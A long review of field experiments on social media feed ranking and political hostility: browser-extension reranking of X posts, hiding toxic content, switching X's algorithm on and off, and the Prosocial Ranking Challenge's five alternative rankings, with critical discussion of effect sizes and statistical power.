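Meta refused to let its academic partners test new feeds designed to make people less hostile. Other researchers have since tested such feeds without any platform's permission by using browser extensions, small programs that users add to their browsers. In 2022 one team hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, but its main results concern how people used the sites, not polarization. In 2024 Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down or up in people's X feeds for a week. Participants who saw fewer of these posts ended up about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more ended up about 2 degrees colder.

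### How the extension works

X sends posts to the browser in batches of about 35, including five ads. Piccardi and colleagues' extension diverts each batch to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders the posts before they appear on screen. A small language model first picks out the political posts, which takes about half a second. A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then answers eight yes-or-no questions about each political post.

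Meanwhile, the user sees X's usual loading symbol for a little longer. The researchers kept the delay short by saving the scores of posts that appeared in many feeds. They also stopped waiting for an answer after eight seconds and counted a missing answer as a "no". The control group's posts went through the same steps and came back in their original order, so both groups waited equally long.

The team explains the technique to other researchers in a practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024). Simpler extensions hide certain posts without reordering the rest, and close the gap so that nothing seems to be missing. Stray and colleagues later built an extension for a longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit.

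### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 742 people, most of them recruited through Twitter ads. For the first two weeks, a browser extension only recorded what participants saw and did. Then, without notice, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies from the treatment group for six weeks.

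The researchers counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. Software estimated what share of human readers would call each text toxic, and the extension hid anything above 30%. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies on the treatment group's screens and lowered the average toxicity score by 73%.

Participants used the platforms a little less when the extension hid toxic posts. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. They also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose revenue, as well as users' time to competitors.

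People may have used the cleaner feeds less without enjoying them less. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than neutral ones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist looking at the replies.

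The average toxicity of the treatment group's own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid anything participants had written. This is relevant to the objection that experiments on individuals can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. If people who see less hostility also write less of it, filtering everyone's feed would reduce hostility by more than the filter alone removes.

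None of this shows whether people felt warmer toward the other party. Toxicity is also a poor measure of political hostility, because it includes insults aimed at football referees but may exclude a politely worded case for jailing the other party's leaders.

An overlapping team later found possible harm to users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, some during the 2024 campaign and some outside it. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.25). A group whose extension hid an equal share of posts at random showed no such effect, so removing posts does not by itself explain the worse symptoms.

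Loneliness rose too, by 0.34 SD. An experiment that measured only polarization would miss these harms. The researchers think hostile posts are often part of how people keep up with friends and with their own political side. Symptoms worsened by 0.19 SD among Democrats and 0.16 among Republicans, but only 0.03 among independents. Most of the hidden toxic political posts with a recognizable leaning came from the user's own side.

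### Paying people to unfollow partisan influencers

People can also see fewer hostile posts by unfollowing the accounts that write them. Rathje and colleagues' *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which researchers gave Twitter/X users incentives to unfollow strongly partisan influencers. Their feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months.

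That percentage is hard to compare with effects measured in degrees. If the control group rated the other party at about 25 degrees, close to the American average, a 23.5% improvement would be almost 6 degrees, nearly three times the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found.

Participants who unfollow partisan accounts at a researcher's request know what has changed, and some may guess what the researcher hopes to find. That could inflate the result, although it's a less convincing explanation for an effect six months later. Unfollowing also continues to affect the feed after the experiment ends, unless the user follows the accounts again.

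### Eight kinds of hostile post

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, specifically targeted political hostility. They looked for posts expressing attitudes from a list of eight, taken from an earlier experiment that had compared 25 ways of reducing those attitudes. They call such content AAPA, for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity.

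| Attitude | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles to help one's party |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other side |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore democratic practices to get one's own candidates elected |
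| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism toward facts that favor the other side's views |

GPT-3.5 gave each political post one point for every attitude it expressed, and a post with at least four points counted as AAPA.

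The team tested the model that identifies political posts on 300 tweets labeled by people. Most human labelers agreed with the model on about 92% of the tweets it marked as political, and the model found about 90% of all the political tweets. For the eight attitudes, the researchers relied on an earlier study in which the AI's labels agreed with those of trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

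Much of what AAPA covers is less extreme than the name suggests. Animosity, distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to appear in the same posts, and a post with all four qualifies even if it doesn't endorse violence or any breach of democratic rules. The instructions to GPT-3.5 were also broad enough that discussing a controversial issue from a political stance could count as biased evaluation. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds qualified as AAPA, or roughly one in ten of all posts. The experiment therefore mostly tested ordinary partisan contempt rather than calls to abandon democracy.

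### Two experiments in the summer of 2024

The team recruited participants from two online survey panels between July 7 and August 14, 2024. During those weeks a gunman tried to assassinate Donald Trump, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Participants had to be American adults who used X on a computer and identified as Democrats or Republicans. They also had to install the extension, which scrolled through about 180 posts in their "For You" feed. The team excluded people if fewer than 5% of those posts were about politics or social issues, which ruled out about a quarter of those screened.

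Of the 1,662 people who enrolled, 1,256 finished, and 66% of these were Democrats. Participants received $20. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they knew their feeds would change but not whether they would see more or less hostile content.

Feeds stayed the same for the first three days, and the treatments ran for the next seven. Of the people who finished, 727 were in an experiment that reduced exposure to AAPA and 529 were in one that increased it, each with its own control group. The researchers measured warmth toward the other party before the experiment and the day after it ended. They also placed short surveys in the feed, colored to stand out from the posts.

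To reduce AAPA, the extension moved each hostile post down by a number of places:

places moved down = position in the feed × AAPA score × 10

A post in third place with a score of 5 moved down 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places. Half of the participants viewed fewer than 94 posts in a day, so most would never have reached it. Chenyan Jia, one of the lead researchers, stresses in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. But in practice the demotion was close to hiding, since the treatment group's exposure to AAPA was 91% lower than the control group's.

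Participants saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day, although the extension demoted an average of 85 posts per person per day. They viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 10.6%, or 17, were AAPA before the treatment, and the extension reduced that number by 91%. The chronological feed tested on Facebook in 2020 made a smaller difference, with people seeing about four fewer uncivil posts a day.

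Increasing exposure to AAPA was harder because the extension only receives the posts that X sends. The researchers took hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning, choosing at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts of the past day. The extension added an average of 11 of these a day. Exposure rose by 23%, or about four posts a day by the same rough calculation.

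### Warmth toward the other party

The table shows the difference between each treatment group and its control group in degrees on the feeling thermometer, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Less AAPA | More AAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to AAPA | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, surveys in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

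Both results from the day after are only just statistically significant. They are more convincing together, because they come from different people and point in opposite directions, as the researchers predicted. If adding and removing hostile posts have equal and opposite effects, the two results can be averaged, with more weight on the more precise one. The average effect is 2.3 degrees, with an interval of about 0.8 to 3.8, but the researchers did not preregister this calculation.

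The true effect may be smaller than these estimates. Based on a pilot study with 70 people, the researchers expected a 95% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 degrees. The published intervals imply that the chance was only about 50% in the first experiment and 40% in the second. When the chance of detection is this low, statistically significant estimates tend to be ones that random error has inflated.

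The surveys in the feed mostly measure immediate reactions. In the experiment that reduced AAPA, the control group had just scrolled past a hostile post when a survey appeared, while the treatment group saw the survey where that post would have been. This might be why the effect was larger in the feed (3.24 degrees) than the day after (2.11), although the intervals overlap a lot.

Adding about 4 hostile posts a day changed attitudes as much as removing 15 did, which is also odd. The added posts scored especially high for hostility, and someone who has read hostile posts for years may not feel much warmer after a week without them. But the estimates are imprecise, so the pattern could be due to chance.

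Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Afterward, 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and the treatment and control groups' comments were so similar that software could not distinguish them.

The evidence that Democrats and Republicans reacted alike is weak. Many reports inferred this because the effects did not differ significantly between the parties. But in the experiment that reduced AAPA, less than a third of participants were Republicans, so the difference would have had to be about 4 degrees, twice the overall effect, to reach significance.

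The results also do not show whether the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the opposing party shrank. The data that Piccardi and colleagues published include ratings of both parties from the survey before the experiment, but only ratings of the opposing party from the survey afterward.

After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, the experiments had no statistically significant effect on the other seven attitudes, including support for partisan violence and undemocratic practices. Levy's experiment with news subscriptions also shifted feelings toward the other party slightly without detectably changing other political attitudes.

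### Emotions and time on X

Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness while scrolling, on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. Calm and excitement did not change. The day after the experiment, the groups' recollections of how they had felt while reading social media did not differ significantly.

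These results seem to conflict with those of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who found worse mental health when they hid toxic posts. But the two teams removed different kinds of posts, and a person can be less angry in the moment and still become lonelier over six weeks. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment was too short to detect such a slow effect.

Accounts of the effect on engagement differ. In the 2024 version of the paper, the researchers report no significant effects. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. In the published version, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, these people spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The participants are the same, so the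 difference must lie in the analysis. The drop of about 10% in average time is close to the 9% drop on Facebook when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, so a real but modest reduction in use is plausible.

### The comparison with three years of national change

Piccardi and colleagues equate their two main effects with 3 and 3.6 years of change in American attitudes, and most news reports repeated the comparison. But at the same yearly rate, the interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees corresponds to between about three months and almost six years of change.

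Northeastern Global News wrote that social media can shift feelings in a week by an amount that usually takes three years. At that weekly rate, people would warm by 110 degrees in a year, which is more than the thermometer's whole range, so the effect must level off or fade, and nobody knows when. The national trend also consists of changes that lasted, whereas the researchers measured this effect one day after the treatment ended.

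Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a University of Toronto psychologist who was not involved in the research, also told Scientific American, in *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, that the effects might dissipate or compound over time. She admired the combination of tight control and a real-world setting. The unfollowing experiments offer some evidence that a change can last, but their intervention continued by itself, since an account stays unfollowed until the user follows it again.

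### What outside experts concluded

Two computer scientists quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* differed on how the study relates to the Meta experiments. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo called the study excellent and said it directly challenged the null result for chronological feeds. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome thought it helped reconcile the mixed evidence, because changing a feed's political balance often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect.

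Quattrociocchi's interpretation fits the evidence better. The chronological feed changed many things at once and removed far fewer hostile posts, so both results could be correct.

*Science* published a commentary, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), by Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who had co-led the Meta project. They welcomed a method that does not need a platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give. They also cautioned against generalizing: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok" (quoted in Beckwith, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*). According to a summary of the commentary, X's looser moderation under Elon Musk makes it hard to compare with Facebook in 2020, and Allen and Tucker question what a 2-point shift means in practice.

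The sample also limits how far the result applies. Everyone in it was a partisan who used X on a computer, and about 32% of the posts they viewed during the first days were political. Among everyone screened, including those who failed the 5% test, the median feed was 12% political. A feed like that probably contains fewer hostile posts, so demoting them would probably have less effect. The researchers also told participants to use X every day and only in a browser, and reminded them each evening. Martin Saveski, another of the lead researchers, told Scientific American that changing feeds in phone apps is technically harder but that the team is exploring it.

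Scientific American's headline goes beyond what the experiment tested. The control groups saw the posts X's algorithm had chosen, the treatment groups saw the same selection with hostile posts demoted or added, and no group had a feed without the algorithm. The results are evidence that hostile posts make people colder toward the other party, but not that the algorithm does. For that to be true, the algorithm would also have to show people more hostile posts than they would see without it.

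## Switching X's algorithm on and off: an experiment of 2023, published in 2026

In the summer of 2023, a year before Piccardi and colleagues' experiments, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own algorithm by comparing the ranked "For You" feed with the chronological "Following" feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that people who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues, while people who switched away from it did not detectably change. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

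### Two comparisons in one experiment

Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues recorded this, then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. That produced four groups:

| Feed before the experiment | Assigned the chronological feed | Assigned the ranked feed |
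|---|---|---|
| Chronological (1,206 people) | Algorithm stayed off | Algorithm switched on |
| Ranked (3,759 people) | Algorithm switched off | Algorithm stayed on |

The researchers compared people only with others in the same row. For example, they measured the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing the 580 people who switched with the 626 who kept the chronological feed. The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram tested only the equivalent of the second row.

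The team did not need X's help because any user could choose either feed. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on the assigned feed and answering the final survey, and could earn up to $10 in total. Their average age was about 50, and 46% were Democrats, 32% independents and 21% Republicans. The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the platform and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump.

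In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Compliance was 89% as measured by a browser extension that some of them used. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last one. Dropout was almost identical for the two assigned feeds, but slightly higher among people who had to change feeds (22.7%) than among those who did not (20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had dropped out, and concluded that dropout does not explain the results.

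### Opinions moved, but feelings toward the parties did not

The table gives intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets for switching the algorithm on. In the first four rows, positive numbers mean more conservative answers.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| All views on policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
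| Criminal investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of X and engagement with it | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off is statistically significant. The top row combines all the questions about policy and the news into one index, which avoids testing many outcomes and reporting only those that changed by chance.

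Among people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. In the first group, 40.9% did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% in the second. People who switched the algorithm on also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

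If switching the algorithm off had fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index would have moved by about −0.12 SD. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching off, so the data rule out a full reversal within seven weeks. The two effects therefore differ in size, not only in statistical significance.

The opinion shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test this reliably. If so, switching the algorithm on increased issue polarization, although the researchers did not measure that directly. People on X in 2023 moved toward the content the new feed added, whereas Republicans in Bail and colleagues' 2017 experiment moved right by a similar amount, 0.11 SD, after following a liberal account.

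The published figures imply a narrow interval for how much switching the algorithm on changed feelings toward the parties, about 0.04 SD on either side of zero. The outcome measure combines affective polarization with partisanship and covers 3,337 people, apparently leaving out most independents. If affective polarization alone was measured as precisely, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found, about 0.08 SD. In a University of St.Gallen statement, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, whereas political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

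### From the ranked feed to the list of followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They propose that the algorithm shows users posts by conservative activists, some users follow those activists, and the activists' posts then keep appearing even in a chronological feed. The researchers collected data on each step.

To see what the algorithm changes, the researchers paid some participants to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds, including the one they weren't using. The extension collected feeds from 784 people before the experiment and 599 after it. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, labeled each post's political leaning and the type of account it came from.

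| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The conservative tilt is modest. Out of 100 posts, the ranked feed had about 17 conservative ones, compared with 15 in the chronological feed, and liberal posts still outnumbered them by almost two to one. The ranked feed also favored activists on both sides. The change for news organizations was much larger, as their share fell by more than half. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, a 2024 audit of Twitter/X, also found less news in the ranked feed, though it counted links to news rather than posts by news organizations. Tweets with such links made up 0.94% of the ranked feed and 3.26%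 of the chronological one.

Opinions moved among Republicans and independents, although their political content changed less than Democrats' did. The conservative share of political posts rose from 52.4% in the chronological feed to 54.2% in the ranked one for Republicans and independents, and from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats. If the added posts persuaded people, who read them mattered more than how many there were. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, one of the researchers, makes a similar point in T-invariant's interview *Social Networks*, saying that the people who can be persuaded are mostly those in doubt.

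The ranked feed includes posts by strangers, so users can discover new accounts to follow. Gauthier and colleagues checked the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment, 556 of whom had started on the chronological feed. In that group, switching the algorithm on increased the following of conservative accounts by 0.17 SD and of conservative activists by 0.18 SD. It had no detectable effect on the following of liberal accounts, liberal activists or news outlets, even though the algorithm promoted liberal activists at least as strongly as conservative ones.

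In raw numbers, the measure for conservative accounts rose from 8.0% to 11.7%. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as the proportion of people who followed any conservative account. It is more likely the average share of followed accounts that were conservative, because they label it that way in one chart and the published interval is too narrow for a yes-or-no measure in a group this small.

New follows also change a user's chronological feed. The extension saved both feeds, so the researchers could compare the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher in the first group (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5), and the share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher (1.0 to 11.3). There had been no such differences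 before the experiment.

Those changes are larger than the two or three points that the algorithm adds directly. A few new follows can make a big difference if the accounts post often, as activists tend to. Zhuravskaya calls the result a "ratchet effect" because the algorithm changes the follow list and switching it off does not undo the change.

### Gaps in the explanation

The experiment did not directly test whether the algorithm's effects last after it is removed, because nobody switched it on and then off again. A press notice from Nature Asia nevertheless says that they do last. Gauthier and colleagues observed that long-time users of the ranked feed followed the same kinds of accounts whether or not they switched to the chronological one. That would happen if the algorithm had changed their follow lists long ago and the change had lasted, or if it had never changed them.

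The groups' opinions after the experiment give some support to a lasting effect. The share without a positive view of Zelensky was 33% among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 41% among those who switched the algorithm on, and 40% to 41% among those who had used the ranked feed before the experiment. Support for Republican policy priorities followed the same pattern. Seven weeks on the ranked feed made chronological users resemble people who had been using it all along. The resemblance could be partly a coincidence, though, because the two kinds of user differed in other ways.

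Users who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white (82% versus 77%) and more often college-educated (63% versus 56%), and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as the autonomy and desire for control that the researchers mention. Perhaps people who avoid the algorithm do so because its recommendations affect them strongly. Switching it on would then change their opinions, while switching it off would do little to the other users, because it had barely affected them in the first place. This would produce the same results as the ratchet even if the algorithm had no lasting effect.

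An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by moving users from the chronological feed to the ranked one, then switching a random half of them back. If the ratchet explanation is right, switching back would not change those users' opinions.

The main result also depends on splitting the sample. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, preregistered the experiment as a single comparison of ranked and chronological feeds, and the public entry doesn't mention separate analyses by previous feed. In the published results, the ranked feed moved former chronological users 0.12 SD to the right on the combined index. Three times as many people were already using the ranked feed, and those who kept it ended up about 0.02 SD to the left of those who gave it up. The weighted average of the two effects, which approximates the preregistered comparison, is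 a shift of about 0.02 SD to the right, with an interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.06, which is a null result.

The split is still defensible, because Gauthier and colleagues asked participants about their previous feed before assigning anyone to a new one, and there is an obvious reason to expect adding an algorithm to have a different effect from removing it. The result for the combined index (P = 0.004) would also remain significant after a correction for a handful of comparisons. But it is less secure than a result from an analysis the researchers had publicly committed to in advance.

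The size of the effect is uncertain too. With 1,206 people, the switching-on comparison could reliably detect effects no smaller than about 0.12 SD, which was also the estimate. As in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments, chance may have inflated the result.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from even fewer people. Fewer than half of the former chronological users shared their follow lists. At the end, 599 people ran the extension. If about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed, as in the full sample, the finding about those users' later feeds is based on roughly 150 people.

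The researchers also did not randomize whom people followed, so they can't show that the new follows caused the change in opinion. Seeing less news could also explain it, since people who switched the algorithm on saw fewer posts from liberal news outlets. Zhuravskaya told T-invariant that separating the two explanations would take a different experiment with an algorithm designed by researchers. When long-time users of the ranked feed switched it off, they saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, but their opinions did not detectably change. This counts against the news explanation, at least for them.

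### Where the conservative tilt comes from

The algorithm's tilt to the right predates Musk's ownership. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports an experiment in which the company kept nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed. The algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

Zhuravskaya says that the 2023 experiment can't show whether the algorithm deliberately favors conservative posts or promotes whatever keeps people on the platform. She sees an indirect sign of the second explanation: users who were shown activists from both sides began following additional activists only on the conservative side. Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also thinks that the shift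 in opinion may be a by-product of ranking by engagement. He adds that the same kind of ranking could favor a different political side in another country.

Later audits still found a tilt to the right. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate American users of various political types on 1,120 X accounts for 24 days from Election Day 2024. The "For You" feed contained more right-leaning posts than the "Following" feed, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Grabowicz (2025) found that X's default feed in Germany showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party, possibly in part because AfD posts attract more likes and reposts.

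Morosini and colleagues also found more toxic and polarizing posts in the ranked feed. This makes it harder to explain why the feed did not detectably change affective polarization, since adding hostile posts made people colder toward the other party in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. The ranked feed of 2023 may have added fewer hostile posts than that experiment did, or other changes to the feed may have offset their effect.

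The 2023 comparison may also be hard to repeat. Grabowicz describes the "Following" feed as ranked too, with a preference for recent posts. X has also changed its main algorithm, and in August 2026 it published its current ranking weights, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The direction and size of the effect could be different today.

### Which null results from 2020 this could explain

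In 2020, Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months, but the users kept the friends, pages and groups they had accumulated. If the algorithm had influenced their opinions partly through whom they followed, three months without it might not have reversed that influence. The null result for opinions therefore doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm never affected users' opinions.

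The experiments also measured different outcomes. Guess and colleagues measured issue polarization, which would stay the same if a feed moved both parties to the right by the same amount. Their experiment could have missed a shift like the one on X for this reason alone.

The mechanism explains the other feed experiments from 2020 less well. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from like-minded accounts that people already followed, the content a ratchet would preserve, and also found no significant change in opinions. Gauthier and colleagues argue that paying people to leave a platform has political effects because it cuts them off from the accounts they follow. That argument fits the 2018 deactivation experiment better than the larger one in 2020, which did not detectably change issue polarization.

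The mechanism does not explain the 2020 null result for affective polarization. It can explain a null result only where switching the algorithm on has an effect that switching it off does not undo, and on X, switching it on did not detectably change affective polarization.

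## 2024–2026: Five alternative rankings tested for six months

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X already offered. For the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to design new ranking algorithms and tested five of them on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 presidential election. On average, the new rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The result is barely statistically significant, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

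### The competition

Teams competing for $60,000 in prizes had until April 2024 to submit a working algorithm that could reorder, remove or add posts on all three platforms. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the judges looked for a plausible theory of how the change would affect people, a goal worth pursuing, and software fast enough to run while a feed loads. An entry also could not make the feed so unpleasant that people quit the experiment, because the groups would then no longer be comparable. The judges included Bail, Guess and Tucker, who had led some of the earlier experiments on Twitter and Facebook.

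The judges picked eight finalists, but the organizers could afford to test only three. They added two rankings of their own, built on software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw helped pay to test these two, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* puts the cost of the whole project at almost a million dollars.

Several of the entries were forms of bridging-based ranking, which favors posts that people on both political sides are likely to value. The two main ways to find such posts are to check the text for qualities such as respect or curiosity, and to look for approval from people who usually disagree, as X does in Community Notes, its system for attaching user-written corrections to posts.

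None of the five tested rankings used actual approval from users on both political sides. A finalist from CNetS, a research center at Indiana University, would have come closer by favoring posts that drew positive reactions from people with a wide range of political views, but it was not among the three winners.

### How the five rankings work

The first ranking, Uprank Bridging, moves posts and comments up if their text seems constructive. Jigsaw's software scores each text on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity (mentioning shared interests or outlooks), compassion, respect and curiosity. The ranking sorts by the average score. It applies to all posts and comments with text, including nonpolitical ones.

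Jigsaw trained the software on comments that people had rated. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), seven American raters scored 11,973 online comments and met regularly with the researchers to refine the definitions. In tests, the software was fairly good at these judgments. It scored a compassionate comment higher than one that was not compassionate 91% of the time. A seventh quality, nuance, was dropped because the software mostly gave higher scores to long comments.

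The second ranking, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, uses the same average but subtracts points for hostility:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and "us versus them" language. Toxicity includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. Three invented posts with invented scores show the difference:

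| Post | Bridging | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My brother votes the other way. I asked him why, and now I see his point about farm prices." | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| "I nursed my mother and I feel for every family. The crooks who cut her care should rot." | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "The library opens at nine tomorrow." | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

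The first ranking puts the angry post about the speaker's mother well above the library notice, and the second puts it just below. Both rankings changed feeds a lot. In a batch of 50 posts on X, the average post moved about 15 places.

Challenging Stereotypes, the third ranking, replaced the most political fifth of a feed's posts with posts that break political stereotypes. The team collected candidates from several hundred pages, accounts and Reddit forums, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate them. The examples in its instructions to the model include news that Texas produces more solar energy than California, and a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democratic politician. The team excluded outrage bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts, and alternated liberal-leaning posts with conservative-leaning ones. If no stereotype-breaking posts were available, the ranking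 used posts that a person would probably disagree with from a source they usually agree with, or the reverse.

Diverse Approval replaced every post about politics or social issues with one that a language model predicted would appeal to both parties. GPT-4o-mini rated how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find each candidate post, from 1 to 5. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and the lower rating counted as its score. For example, a governor's announcement of shorter waiting times at veterans' hospitals, rated 4 for Republicans and 3 for Democrats, would qualify with a score of 3. A joke about Donald Trump rated 1 for Republicans and 5 for Democrats would be excluded. The team did not systematically check these predictions against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats.

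The last ranking, Add News, inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets without removing anything. These posts make up as much as 15% of what a person sees, with about half from moderate sources and a quarter from each side. The software picks stories similar to posts already in the person's feed, so a baseball fan might get a report on public money for a new stadium. Levy's Facebook experiment also added news, but participants had to choose to subscribe, and each outlet leaned clearly to one side.

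### Participants and timing

Piccardi and colleagues had used a browser extension to change feeds on X. Stray and colleagues extended the method to three platforms at once. Feeds took a second or two to load, including for the control group. To get people used to the delay, the researchers increased it gradually over the first two weeks, before they changed anyone's feed.

More than 250,000 people started a screening survey, but only 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 both completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Participants had to use at least one of the three platforms, and at least 30% of their social media use had to be on a computer. The researchers promised them $5 for each of two later surveys. In the final sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 43% had a college degree.

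The heavy dropout in the first week happened while everyone still had an ordinary feed, so it does not bias the comparison between groups. But the people who stayed were unusually willing to put up with the software, which makes the sample less typical.

The rankings started at different times because building the software took longer than planned:

| | Two Jigsaw rankings | Other three rankings |
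|---|---|---|
| Start on X and Reddit | September 6 | October 5–6 |
| Start on Facebook | September 6 | October 21 |
| Second survey (5,700 responses) | October 29 – November 5 | October 29 – November 5 |
| Final survey (3,739 responses) | January 10–20 | January 10–20 |

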